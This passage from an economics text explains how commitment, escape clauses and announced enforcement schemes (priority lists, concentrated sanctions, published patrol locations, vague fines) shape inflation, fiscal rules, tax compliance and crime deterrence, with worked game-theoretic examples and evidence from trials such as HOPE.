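The inflation game shows what such a clause can achieve. Suppose a shock raises unemployment by 60 in one year in 20, a shock lowers it by 60 in another one in 20, and the other years are normal. The policymaker must deliver inflation of 40 or personally lose 3,000 points. If people expect the policymaker to abandon the target only after a shock that raises unemployment, they expect inflation of about 43 on average. Abandoning the target in a normal year would then gain about 690 points, less than the penalty, so the policymaker keeps to it. After a shock that raises unemployment, abandoning it would gain about 9,100,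 so the policymaker accepts the 3,000-point loss and lets inflation rise.

But suppose people expect inflation of 80. Abandoning the target then gains 4,800 points even in a normal year, so the policymaker abandons it, and people were right to expect 80. The table shows society's average score, which excludes the policymaker's personal loss.

| Policy | Average score |
|---|---|
| Ideal flexible rule | 4,960 |
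| Escape clause that people expect only in an emergency | 4,701 |
| Fixed rate with no escape | 4,480 |
| Escape clause that people expect in normal years too | 3,360 |
| Discretion | 3,360 |

Obstfeld (1991), in *Destabilizing Effects of Exchange-Rate Escape Clauses*, warned of this danger in the European Monetary System, whose members fixed their exchange rates but could change them if they accepted some political damage. A well-designed escape clause could improve on a permanently fixed rate, but it could also produce an equilibrium far worse than a permanently fixed rate would.

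A country can suffer even if it never uses the clause. Workers who fear a devaluation ask for higher wages in advance, and if the devaluation doesn't come, labour is too expensive and unemployment stays high. Obstfeld thought this probably described Italy, where unemployment was 12 per cent in 1989 and labour costs rose by 6.3 per cent, against a European Community average of 2.6 per cent. He acknowledged that Italy's large public debt may have been part of the reason.

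In September 1992, investors came to expect Britain to leave the European Exchange Rate Mechanism. The government announced two interest rate increases in one day, from 10 per cent to 15 per cent, and left that evening. Investors' expectation of an exit had made staying much more expensive. But Britain was also in a recession, and staying would have been painful anyway, so the episode doesn't show that expectations alone forced the government out.

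A higher penalty for escape can sometimes remove the bad equilibrium. In the inflation example, a penalty of 5,000 points would keep the policymaker to the target in normal years, even if people expected 80, and would still allow an escape after the bad shock. If the shocks were half as large, no penalty would achieve both, and the government would have to choose between a clause that might cause the crisis and one that nobody would use when it was needed.

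### Promises that may not last

A rule can also fail because a new minister or governor drops it. Ernst Schaumburg and Andrea Tambalotti modelled this in 2007. In their model, the central bank has a fixed chance each period of abandoning its plan and making a new one, and the public knows that chance. They found that most of the gain from commitment comes at fairly low levels of credibility.

The inflation game gives a similar result. Suppose there is an even chance that the bank's promise of 40 will bind it. As in the earlier example of a bank that might be the type that always delivers 40, people expect 50 and a bank that is free chooses 60. The average score is 4,800, compared with 3,600 under discretion and 5,200 under full commitment, so half a commitment secures three-quarters of the gain. In general, if the promise binds with probability q, it secures a share of

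3q/(1 + 2q).

A one-in-ten chance that the central bank is bound by its rule achieves a quarter of the gain from full commitment, and a one-in-four chance achieves half. The first increases in this chance help most because they lower expected inflation, which also makes a bank that is free to set its own policy less inclined to inflate.

Davide Debortoli and Ricardo Nunes found in 2010 that if governments sometimes revise their tax plans, the average tax on capital stays above zero even in the long run, because each new plan starts with a tax on existing capital.

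People may also respond less to a partial commitment than these models assume, as the students did in the experiment by Galiani and colleagues.

If weak commitments do help, an authority may be able to get some of the benefit without a law. Charles Plosser, a former president of the Philadelphia Fed, thinks that full commitment is impossible in a democracy and that officials are very reluctant to give up what some of them call "optionality". In *Commitment, Rules, and Discretion* (2016), he suggests that the Fed regularly publish the interest rates that several simple rules would imply and explain why its own choice differs. Its staff already calculate these rates. The Fed would keep all its legal freedom, but departing from the rules would become more awkward.

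### The value of waiting

A government that doesn't bind itself today can still do so next year. Economists usually compare a permanent rule with permanent discretion, and Haubrich and Ritter argue that this comparison undervalues discretion. They assume that the government sees the year's shock before it decides whether to adopt a simple rule.

Suppose a government with the scores from the inflation game has two years left, and this year is normal. Next year is equally likely to be normal or to bring a shock of 65 units, which could raise or lower unemployment with equal probability. Of three possible policies, the government loses least if it uses discretion this year and adopts a fixed rate next year only if that year is normal. It then loses about 5,410 points over the two years, measured against a perfect score. It loses about 5,825 if it adopts the fixed rate now, and about 6,210 if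 it uses discretion in both years.

Waiting to adopt a rule is more attractive when the future is more uncertain, because the government can avoid being stuck with the rule after a large shock. In a longer example with numbers that Haubrich and Ritter consider plausible, a permanent rule beats permanent discretion whatever the current shock, but a government that can wait should do so in about 30 per cent of years. The delay is usually short, and the chance of still having no rule after five years is about one in 400.

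Real governments can also abandon rules, but they suffer a loss when they do. In Haubrich and Ritter's model, this makes policy depend on history. A government that already has a rule keeps it through a moderately large shock to avoid that loss, while a government without the rule would not adopt it in the same conditions. Two countries with identical economies may therefore both be right to follow different policies.

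This argument counts against adopting a rule in the middle of a crisis, but it gives little support for permanent discretion. The argument also depends on the rule being crude, because a government that could write the right response to every shock into its rule would have much less reason to delay adopting it.

### How often governments keep fiscal rules

The number of countries with fiscal rules rose from seven in 1990 to 92 in 2015. Halac and Yared cite International Monetary Fund research that found governments complied with their limits only about half the time. Breaches were more common where legal and political institutions were weak, where the limits were strict, and after bad shocks to the budget. This fits Halac and Yared's theory, in which weak penalties and extreme needs make a breach worthwhile.

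Actual penalties fit the theory less well. The best rule in their model imposes the largest possible penalty after every breach. In 2016 the European Union had grounds to fine Spain and Portugal for their deficits but set both fines at zero. EU governments that broke the rules did pay between 0.5 and 1.5 percentage points more to borrow than those that complied, although investors may have been reacting to the larger deficits rather than the breach itself. A breach can also weaken the rule for later governments. After Chile's government broke its fiscal rule in 2009, the next administration continued to ignore it.

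Governments suspended or rewrote several major rules in 2025. In July the EU let 15 member states use an escape clause that allows extra defence spending of up to 1.5 per cent of GDP a year until 2028. The clause covers one kind of spending and has a ceiling and an end date, all features recommended in the theory. In the same month nine EU countries were under the excessive deficit procedure.

Germany changed its constitution in March 2025 to exempt most defence spending from its borrowing limit, and created a separate €500 billion infrastructure fund. The change needed a two-thirds majority in both houses. The outgoing parliament passed it after an election, because parties that might have blocked it had won more than a third of the seats in the new one. The limit had restrained German borrowing for years, but the main parties loosened it when their view of what the country needed changed.

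The United States limits its federal debt by law, and Congress raised that limit by $5 trillion in July 2025. Congress has raised, extended or redefined it almost 80 times since 1960, so few people expect it to restrain borrowing for long.

Colombia's government suspended its fiscal rule for three years in June 2025, against the advice of the independent committee that monitors the rule. The law allowed a suspension in exceptional circumstances, and the government could decide whether the circumstances were exceptional because the committee's opinion was not binding. Two credit-rating agencies downgraded the country's debt within weeks.

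## Announced enforcement against many agents

Tax offices, police forces and regulators deal with far more people than they could punish. Each person's risk of punishment therefore depends on how many others break the rule, which isn't true when one inspector faces one firm. An authority can change that risk without hiring anyone, by announcing whom it will punish first or where it will look.

### Punishing by list

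Suppose three firms can each gain 1 by violating a rule. A sanction costs a firm 2.5, and the regulator can impose only one. If several firms violate, the regulator sanctions one of them at random.

| Other firms that violate | Violator's chance of a sanction | Violator's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | −1.5 |
| One | 1/2 | −0.25 |
| Two | 1/3 | 0.17 |

A firm that complies gets 0, so it prefers to violate only if both others do. "All comply" and "all violate" are therefore both equilibria. When all violate, the regulator uses its sanction every time and deters nobody. A firm unsure of what the others will do violates only if it thinks each of them will violate with a probability above about 83 per cent.

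Now suppose the regulator publishes a list of the firms, A, B and C, and commits to punish whichever violator appears first on it. Firm A is certain to be punished if it violates, so it complies whatever the others do. Firm B can infer that A will comply and that B itself would therefore be punished for a violation, so it complies too. Firm C reasons the same way. "All comply" is now the only equilibrium, and the regulator never has to use its sanction.

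More capacity would also remove the bad equilibrium. If the regulator could impose two sanctions, a violator would face at least a two-thirds chance of being sanctioned, and no firm would gain by violating. But the capacity needed grows with the number of firms. With 100 firms, the regulator would need enough capacity to sanction 41 under random enforcement, but still only one with a list. Chassang, Del Carpio and Kapon reach the same conclusion for taxes in *Using Divide and Conquer to Improve Tax Collection*. If taxpayers reason without error, a suitable order of priority can make high collection the only outcome consistent with their reasoning about one another.

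One firm's error can undo compliance by the firms after it on the list. If firm A violates anyway, the regulator uses its only sanction on A, and B and C can violate without punishment. A regulator that knows A will violate regardless should put it last, so that A takes the sanction and the other two still comply. Small doubts also add up over a long list, because a firm complies only if it sees at least a 40 per cent chance that everyone ahead of it has complied. If each firm slips up 5 per cent of the time, the first 18 firms will want to comply and the nineteenth won't.

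A district of Lima tried a version designed to address such problems. Kapon, Del Carpio and Chassang (2024), in *Using Divide-and-Conquer to Improve Tax Collection*, ranked property taxpayers by the revenue the district could expect from each, relative to the enforcement capacity needed to collect it. The district then sent threats in small batches. When people paid, it used the freed capacity to threaten the next batch. An office that can act against 50 households, and expects at least half of those it threatens to pay, can threaten 100 at a time and still carry out every threat.

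The trial randomly assigned 13,432 taxpayers to this system or to a copy of the city's usual one. Revenue was 9.4 per cent higher under the new system over five months, according to the abstract of a seminar talk by Del Carpio. The published paper uses a model to estimate that the gain would be roughly 10 per cent if the number of collection actions stayed the same. That gain is useful for a tax office, but much smaller than the jump from no compliance to full compliance in the example. Real taxpayers differ in what they can pay, and many probably don't work out what their neighbours will do.

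### Concentrating on a few offenders at a time

Mark Kleiman, an American scholar of crime policy, thought that the same trap explained much ordinary crime. On the blog The Volokh Conspiracy, he compared it to a classroom that could end up either quiet or in uproar with the same teacher and children. If the class is quiet, the teacher can deal with the one child who throws a spitball, and the others learn from it. If it is in uproar, the teacher is busy breaking up a fight, and everyone learns that spitballs go unpunished.

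Kleiman (2005), in *When Brute Force Fails*, proposed concentrating enforcement on one place or group until offending there fell, then moving the spare capacity to the next. Kleiman and Beau Kilmer called this dynamic concentration and studied it with game theory and simulations in *The Dynamics of Deterrence* (2009). People in this kind of simulation learn from what happens to them rather than calculating equilibria. The programmer samil, who rebuilt a version from Kleiman's later book, quotes its rules: a probation officer can punish at most eight violators a week, and each probationer starts with some probability of violating, which rises after every unpunished violation and falls after every sanction.

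Suppose, for illustration, that there are 100 probationers, a sanction lowers a person's weekly probability of violating by 10 percentage points, and an unpunished violation raises it by 2. Eight sanctions a week lower the group's total by 80 points, and 40 unpunished violations raise it by 80, so the tipping point is 48 violations a week. Behaviour improves below that number until hardly anyone violates, and worsens above it until everyone does.

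If everyone starts with a 60 per cent probability of violating, there are about 60 violations a week. That is above the tipping point of 48 for an officer who picks violators at random and can impose eight sanctions a week. Temporarily increasing capacity to 11 sanctions a week would solve the problem. The tipping point would rise to 66, so violations would start to fall, and once they were safely below 48 the officer could go back to eight sanctions.

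Without extra capacity, the officer can tell eight probationers that every violation will bring a sanction. The officer can always keep this promise, and the eight stop violating after six sanctions each. As they improve, the officer extends the promise to others. The rest will have got worse in the meantime, but none needs more than ten sanctions. This takes at most 968 sanctions in total, or a little over two years at eight a week. Random enforcement would use eight sanctions a week forever while everybody went on violating.

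A warning costs nothing and can reduce the number of sanctions needed. If it halved a person's probability of violating before any punishment, someone who would have needed ten sanctions would need only five. In Kleiman and Kilmer's simulations, according to the abstract reprinted in Computational Legal Studies (2009), concentrating sanctions reduced the amount of punishment needed to tip the system, "especially if preceded by warnings." The abstract limits this result to offenders who are deterrable enough.

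### The Hawaiian trial and its replication

Judge Steven Alm had begun a very similar programme in Honolulu in 2004, called Hawaii's Opportunity Probation with Enforcement, or HOPE. He started with a few dozen probationers and warned them in open court that every missed appointment or failed drug test would immediately bring a short stay in jail. The programme then expanded. Angela Hawken and Kleiman evaluated it in a randomised trial with about 500 probationers and reported the results in 2009.

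| After one year | HOPE | Usual probation |
|---|---|---|
| Arrested for a new crime | 21% | 47% |
| Drug tests failed | 13% | 46% |
| Appointments missed | 9% | 23% |
| Probation revoked | 7% | 15% |

These are very large effects for a criminal justice programme, and many other places copied HOPE. The US government then paid for a larger trial, with more than 1,500 probationers in Arkansas, Massachusetts, Oregon and Texas. Pamela Lattimore and colleagues published the results in 2016. About 40 per cent of the HOPE group were arrested again, compared with 44 per cent of those on usual probation, and the difference was not statistically significant. This result is hard to blame on poor execution, since the evaluators rated the execution as very good to excellent.

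This result is consistent with the theory. Concentration has a dramatic effect only where there have been more violations than officers can handle, as in Honolulu, where people on usual probation could violate many times before facing any consequence. Where officers already respond to most violations, concentration should change little. But the new sites may also have had more people whom a few days in jail did not deter, or may have lacked a judge with Alm's personal authority. The replication can't separate these explanations, but it does show that the Honolulu figures are a poor guide to what another court should expect.

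Police forces have used a related approach called focused deterrence. The review *Focused deterrence strategies effects on crime* describes it as a form of advertising, in which the authorities deliver an explicit threat in person to the people most likely to offend. In High Point, North Carolina, the police prepared cases against street drug dealers, arrested the most violent, and showed the others the evidence that would be used against them if they kept dealing. Evaluations of these programmes have mostly found less crime afterwards, but they compare places that chose the approach with places that didn't, so they are weaker evidence than either HOPE trial.

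### Which miles of road to publish

*Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (Edward Lazear, 2006) studies how much an authority should tell people about where it will look for violations. Suppose a road is ten miles long, the police can patrol two of the miles, and a driver gains 1 from speeding on any mile. If the police keep the locations secret, each mile has a one-in-five chance of a patrol. With a fine of 4, the expected fine is 0.8 a mile, less than the gain from speeding, so drivers speed everywhere. With a fine of 6, the expected fine is 1.2 a mile, so they speed nowhere. If the police publish the locations, drivers slow down on those two miles and speed on the other eight with either fine.

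The police should therefore publish the locations if the fine is below 5 and keep them secret if it is higher. Lazear applied the same reasoning to school tests. Pupils who find studying hard may learn nothing if the test could cover anything, but will learn a few topics if the teacher says those are the ones on the test. Pupils who find studying easy learn more when the teacher keeps the questions secret.

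When the fine is 4, the police can do better than either option by announcing that the two patrols will be somewhere on seven named miles.

| What drivers know | Miles without speeding, fine of 4 | Miles without speeding, fine of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly where the two patrols are | 2 | 2 |
| Only that two of the ten miles have patrols | 0 | 10 |
| That two of seven named miles have patrols | 7 | 7 |

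On the seven named miles, the expected fine is 4 × 2/7, or about 1.14, just enough to deter speeding. The police give up deterring speeding on the other three miles because including them would make the expected fine too low.

Eeckhout, Persico and Todd (2010), in *A Theory of Optimal Random Crackdowns*, developed this idea independently of Lazear. In their example, half of a population of 100 would never commit a crime, and the other half would unless they were certain to be caught. The police can check 50 people. If they check people at random, everyone in the second half offends and the crime rate is 1/2. If they announce that they will check everyone with brown eyes, who make up half the population, and nobody with blue eyes, no brown-eyed person offends and the crime rate falls to 1/4. Eye colour is unrelated to crime in this example, and singling out any other half of the population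 would work as well, provided people know which half they are in and cannot change it. Sorting real people by eye colour would be indefensible, so police target particular places and times instead.

In the general model, people differ in what they gain from a crime, the penalty is T, and someone who faces a probability p of a check offends if the gain exceeds pT. If F(x) is the share of people whose gain is at most x, the crime rate in a group with checking rate p is

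1 − F(pT).

The police want the lowest average crime rate for a given average checking rate p. If they divide people into two groups and check them at different rates, the average crime rate lies on a straight line between two points on the curve of crime rate against p. Dividing people therefore reduces crime wherever the curve lies above such a line, which happens when a little checking deters hardly anyone but more checking deters many. If each extra check deters fewer people than the one before, checking everyone at the same rate is best. Eeckhout and colleagues prove that the police never need more than two groups, however people's gains from crime vary.

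In the model of Eeckhout and colleagues, an announced crackdown reduces crime even though people know the exact odds of being caught. Criminologists had often suggested instead that a crackdown works as a bluff, making people overestimate the risk after it ends, so the police should publicise its start and keep quiet about its end.

Police in the Belgian province of East Flanders publish the place and approximate time of some of their radar controls. They plan the schedule at least a month ahead and rotate the controls fairly mechanically, so they don't simply announce controls for the times when people speed most. Eeckhout and colleagues used this to measure deterrence, with records of 6.5 million cars and 206,146 tickets from 2000 to 2003. They estimate that the cost of slightly more enforcement would have been close to the value of the lives it saved. But their estimate of deterrence would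 also include any fast drivers who took another road after hearing of a control.

Drivers in the Indian state of Rajasthan seem to have learned where police checkpoints were and avoided them. Abhijit Banerjee, Esther Duflo and colleagues worked with the police on a randomised trial of checkpoints for drunk drivers. Some police stations kept the checkpoint at the single best location, and others rotated it among three. Rotating checkpoints reduced night-time accidents by 17 per cent and night-time deaths by 25 per cent, while fixed ones had no significant effect. Drivers had to find out for themselves where the checkpoints were, and the researchers' estimates suggest that they learned and adapted. Once drivers know where a fixed checkpoint is, it works much like an announced one, which helps little if they can easily drive round it.

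An authority can also tell people about the risk case by case. *How Bayesian Persuasion Can Help* (Hernández and Neeman, 2023) describes a driver who will park illegally because the average risk of a sanction is too low to deter her. If the city tells her each time whether she would be sanctioned, she is deterred only when the answer is yes, which is one case in four. By the logic of the prosecutor's reports in an earlier section, the city could deter her more often by also warning her in some cases when no inspector is near, provided it could commit to limiting these false warnings.

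### Leaving the fine vague

An authority can also reveal or withhold the size of the penalty. In *Deterrence Effects of Enforcement Schemes* (*Management Science*, 2021), Agranov and Buyalskaya compared ways of announcing the same fines. They asked 424 students in San Diego what they would report for each of five cards, numbered 1 to 5, and the computer then drew one card for payment. A report earned $2 times the number reported, so a student with a 1 could earn $10 instead of $2 by lying. In every group except the baseline, the computer audited 20 per cent of reports and fined any lies it found.

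| Group | What students knew about the fine | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | No audits and no fines | 84 |
| Fixed | $5 | 80 |
| Random | $3 or $7, with equal chances | 88 |
| Minimum | At least $3 | 92 |
| Maximum | At most $7 | 80 |

In the minimum and maximum groups, the fine was also equally likely to be $3 or $7, but the students didn't know this. A student who lied and reported a 5 earned $9 on average in all four groups with fines, while even a student with a 4 could earn only $8 honestly. A student who cared only about average earnings would therefore always have lied.

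In the baseline group, 64 per cent of the students reported a 5 for every card and 23 per cent told the truth about every card. "At least $3" was the only announcement that significantly reduced lying overall, though it was not significantly better than the random or maximum fine. The fixed fine of $5 did not significantly reduce lying overall, so on this evidence an organisation that audited people and announced a fixed fine would have wasted its money. The choice of announcement mattered most for cards 2 and 3, because the gain from lying was so large for card 1 that no announcement helped and so small for card 4 that they all did.

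A follow-up experiment measured what fines students expected. About half expected their own fine to be above average. Lying was correlated with the fine students expected for themselves, not with the fine they expected for others. The wording "at least $3" led them to expect a higher fine than "at most $7" did.

The experiment took about five minutes, whereas people who break a rule often would learn what the fines really are. The chance of an audit was 20 per cent however many students lied, so the experiment did not test priority lists or safety in numbers. An authority that has kept the odds of punishment vague may also find that people hardly react when it raises them. In a tax experiment that Agranov and Buyalskaya describe, people responded to a change in the chance of punishment when they knew the odds, but hardly at all when the odds were ambiguous.

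### When the time comes to punish

All the schemes for lists and patrols assume that the authority does what it announced. Eeckhout and colleagues say explicitly that their police chief can commit. Without commitment, a chief who wants to write tickets would rather send patrols to the miles where everyone is speeding, because patrols on the published miles catch nobody if drivers obey there. The regulator with a list has a similar problem if a sanction takes time and money, because punishing firm A after it has violated does not undo the violation. If all three firms have violated, the regulator may also prefer to punish whichever did the most harm. Firm A would then no longer be certain of a sanction, and the reasoning that led B and C to comply would fail too.

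Deterrence often outlasts the enforcement that produced it. In *Residual Deterrence*, Dilmé and Garrett (2017) cite studies in which bakeries cut their mark-ups after the US government prosecuted others for price fixing, and paper mills polluted less after the authorities fined mills nearby. They ask why a regulator would keep inspecting while few firms offend, and why firms would expect it to. When the ordinary inspection game is played repeatedly, a conviction does not affect later offending.

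They answer that starting to inspect costs extra. A regulator new to an industry has to hire specialists, buy equipment and learn the case law. Suppose an inspection costs the regulator 1, starting up after a pause costs another 2, and a conviction is worth 10 to it. In a single round, firms that know the regulator has been idle offend 30 per cent of the time, because at that rate an inspection costing 3 breaks even. If they know it was active in the last round, the rate is 10 per cent. A conviction proves that the regulator was active, so offending falls. As time passes without another conviction, firms think it increasingly likely that the regulator has stopped, and offending rises again. In the repeated game, the regulator also counts the start-up costs it saves by continuing to inspect, so the rates differ, but the pattern is the same.

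This regulator needs no commitment because it wants convictions. Dilmé and Garrett think this is realistic, since agencies and police officers often get credit for winning cases rather than for deterring offences. They also consider a regulator that cares only about reducing offences. Convictions can still be followed by periods of low offending, but in another equilibrium the regulator never inspects, because a conviction would not change firms' behaviour and so would not benefit the regulator.

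Punishment can also become pointless because too many people have already broken the rule. *On dynamic deterrence in collective protests* (Jehiel and Leduc, 2026) studies a government that can repress a protest only once, for instance because a second attempt would be too politically damaging. Activists decide one after another whether to join, and the government can arrest a limited number of participants at random. It delays acting because it wants to keep its one chance for as long as the threat still frightens people. Jehiel and Leduc mention the hesitation of the governments in Cairo in 2011 and Beijing in 1989.

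Suppose that joining a protest is worth 1 to an activist, being arrested is worth −5, and the government can make ten arrests. A crackdown deters a new participant only while the protest has fewer than 50 people, since with 50 the expected loss from arrest is 10/50 × 5 = 1. At 49, the government would crack down because one more participant would end its ability to deter. The person who would be the forty-ninth foresees this and stays home, so the protest can't grow beyond 48. The threat to crack down at 49 is therefore believable without any commitment. If a protest needs at least 60 people to achieve anything, nobody joins.

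Here, a government that can make more arrests may face a larger protest. If it can make 20 arrests, it keeps its deterrent until the protest reaches 100, so it waits longer and the protest can grow to 98. The outcome can be even worse for the government if activists can't see how many others have joined, because it may hold back to avoid revealing the number, and the protest may pass the point at which arrests deter anyone. Jehiel and Leduc suggest that such a government could gain from having an independent source publish the size of the protest. A government that can act several times has less reason to delay. One that can commit to punishing particular individuals, such as people who write time-stamped posts online, can react much more slowly and still deter people.

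Even a credible announcement may take years to have its full effect, because people can't undo what they did under the old policy. *Dynamics of Deterrence* (Guler and Michaud 2024) makes this argument about prison sentences in the United States. Someone who turned to crime when sentences were light may have a criminal record and little work experience by the time sentences become heavier. Honest work then pays that person badly, so the new threat deters them less than it would a teenager who has not yet chosen between crime and work. Guler and Michaud find support for this in differences between generations. Their model also produces changes in crime and imprisonment similar to those in the United States after 1980, along with rising inequality and falling employment. A trial that follows adult offenders for a year, as the one in Honolulu did, can't measure how a lasting policy would affect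 people who were still children when it began.
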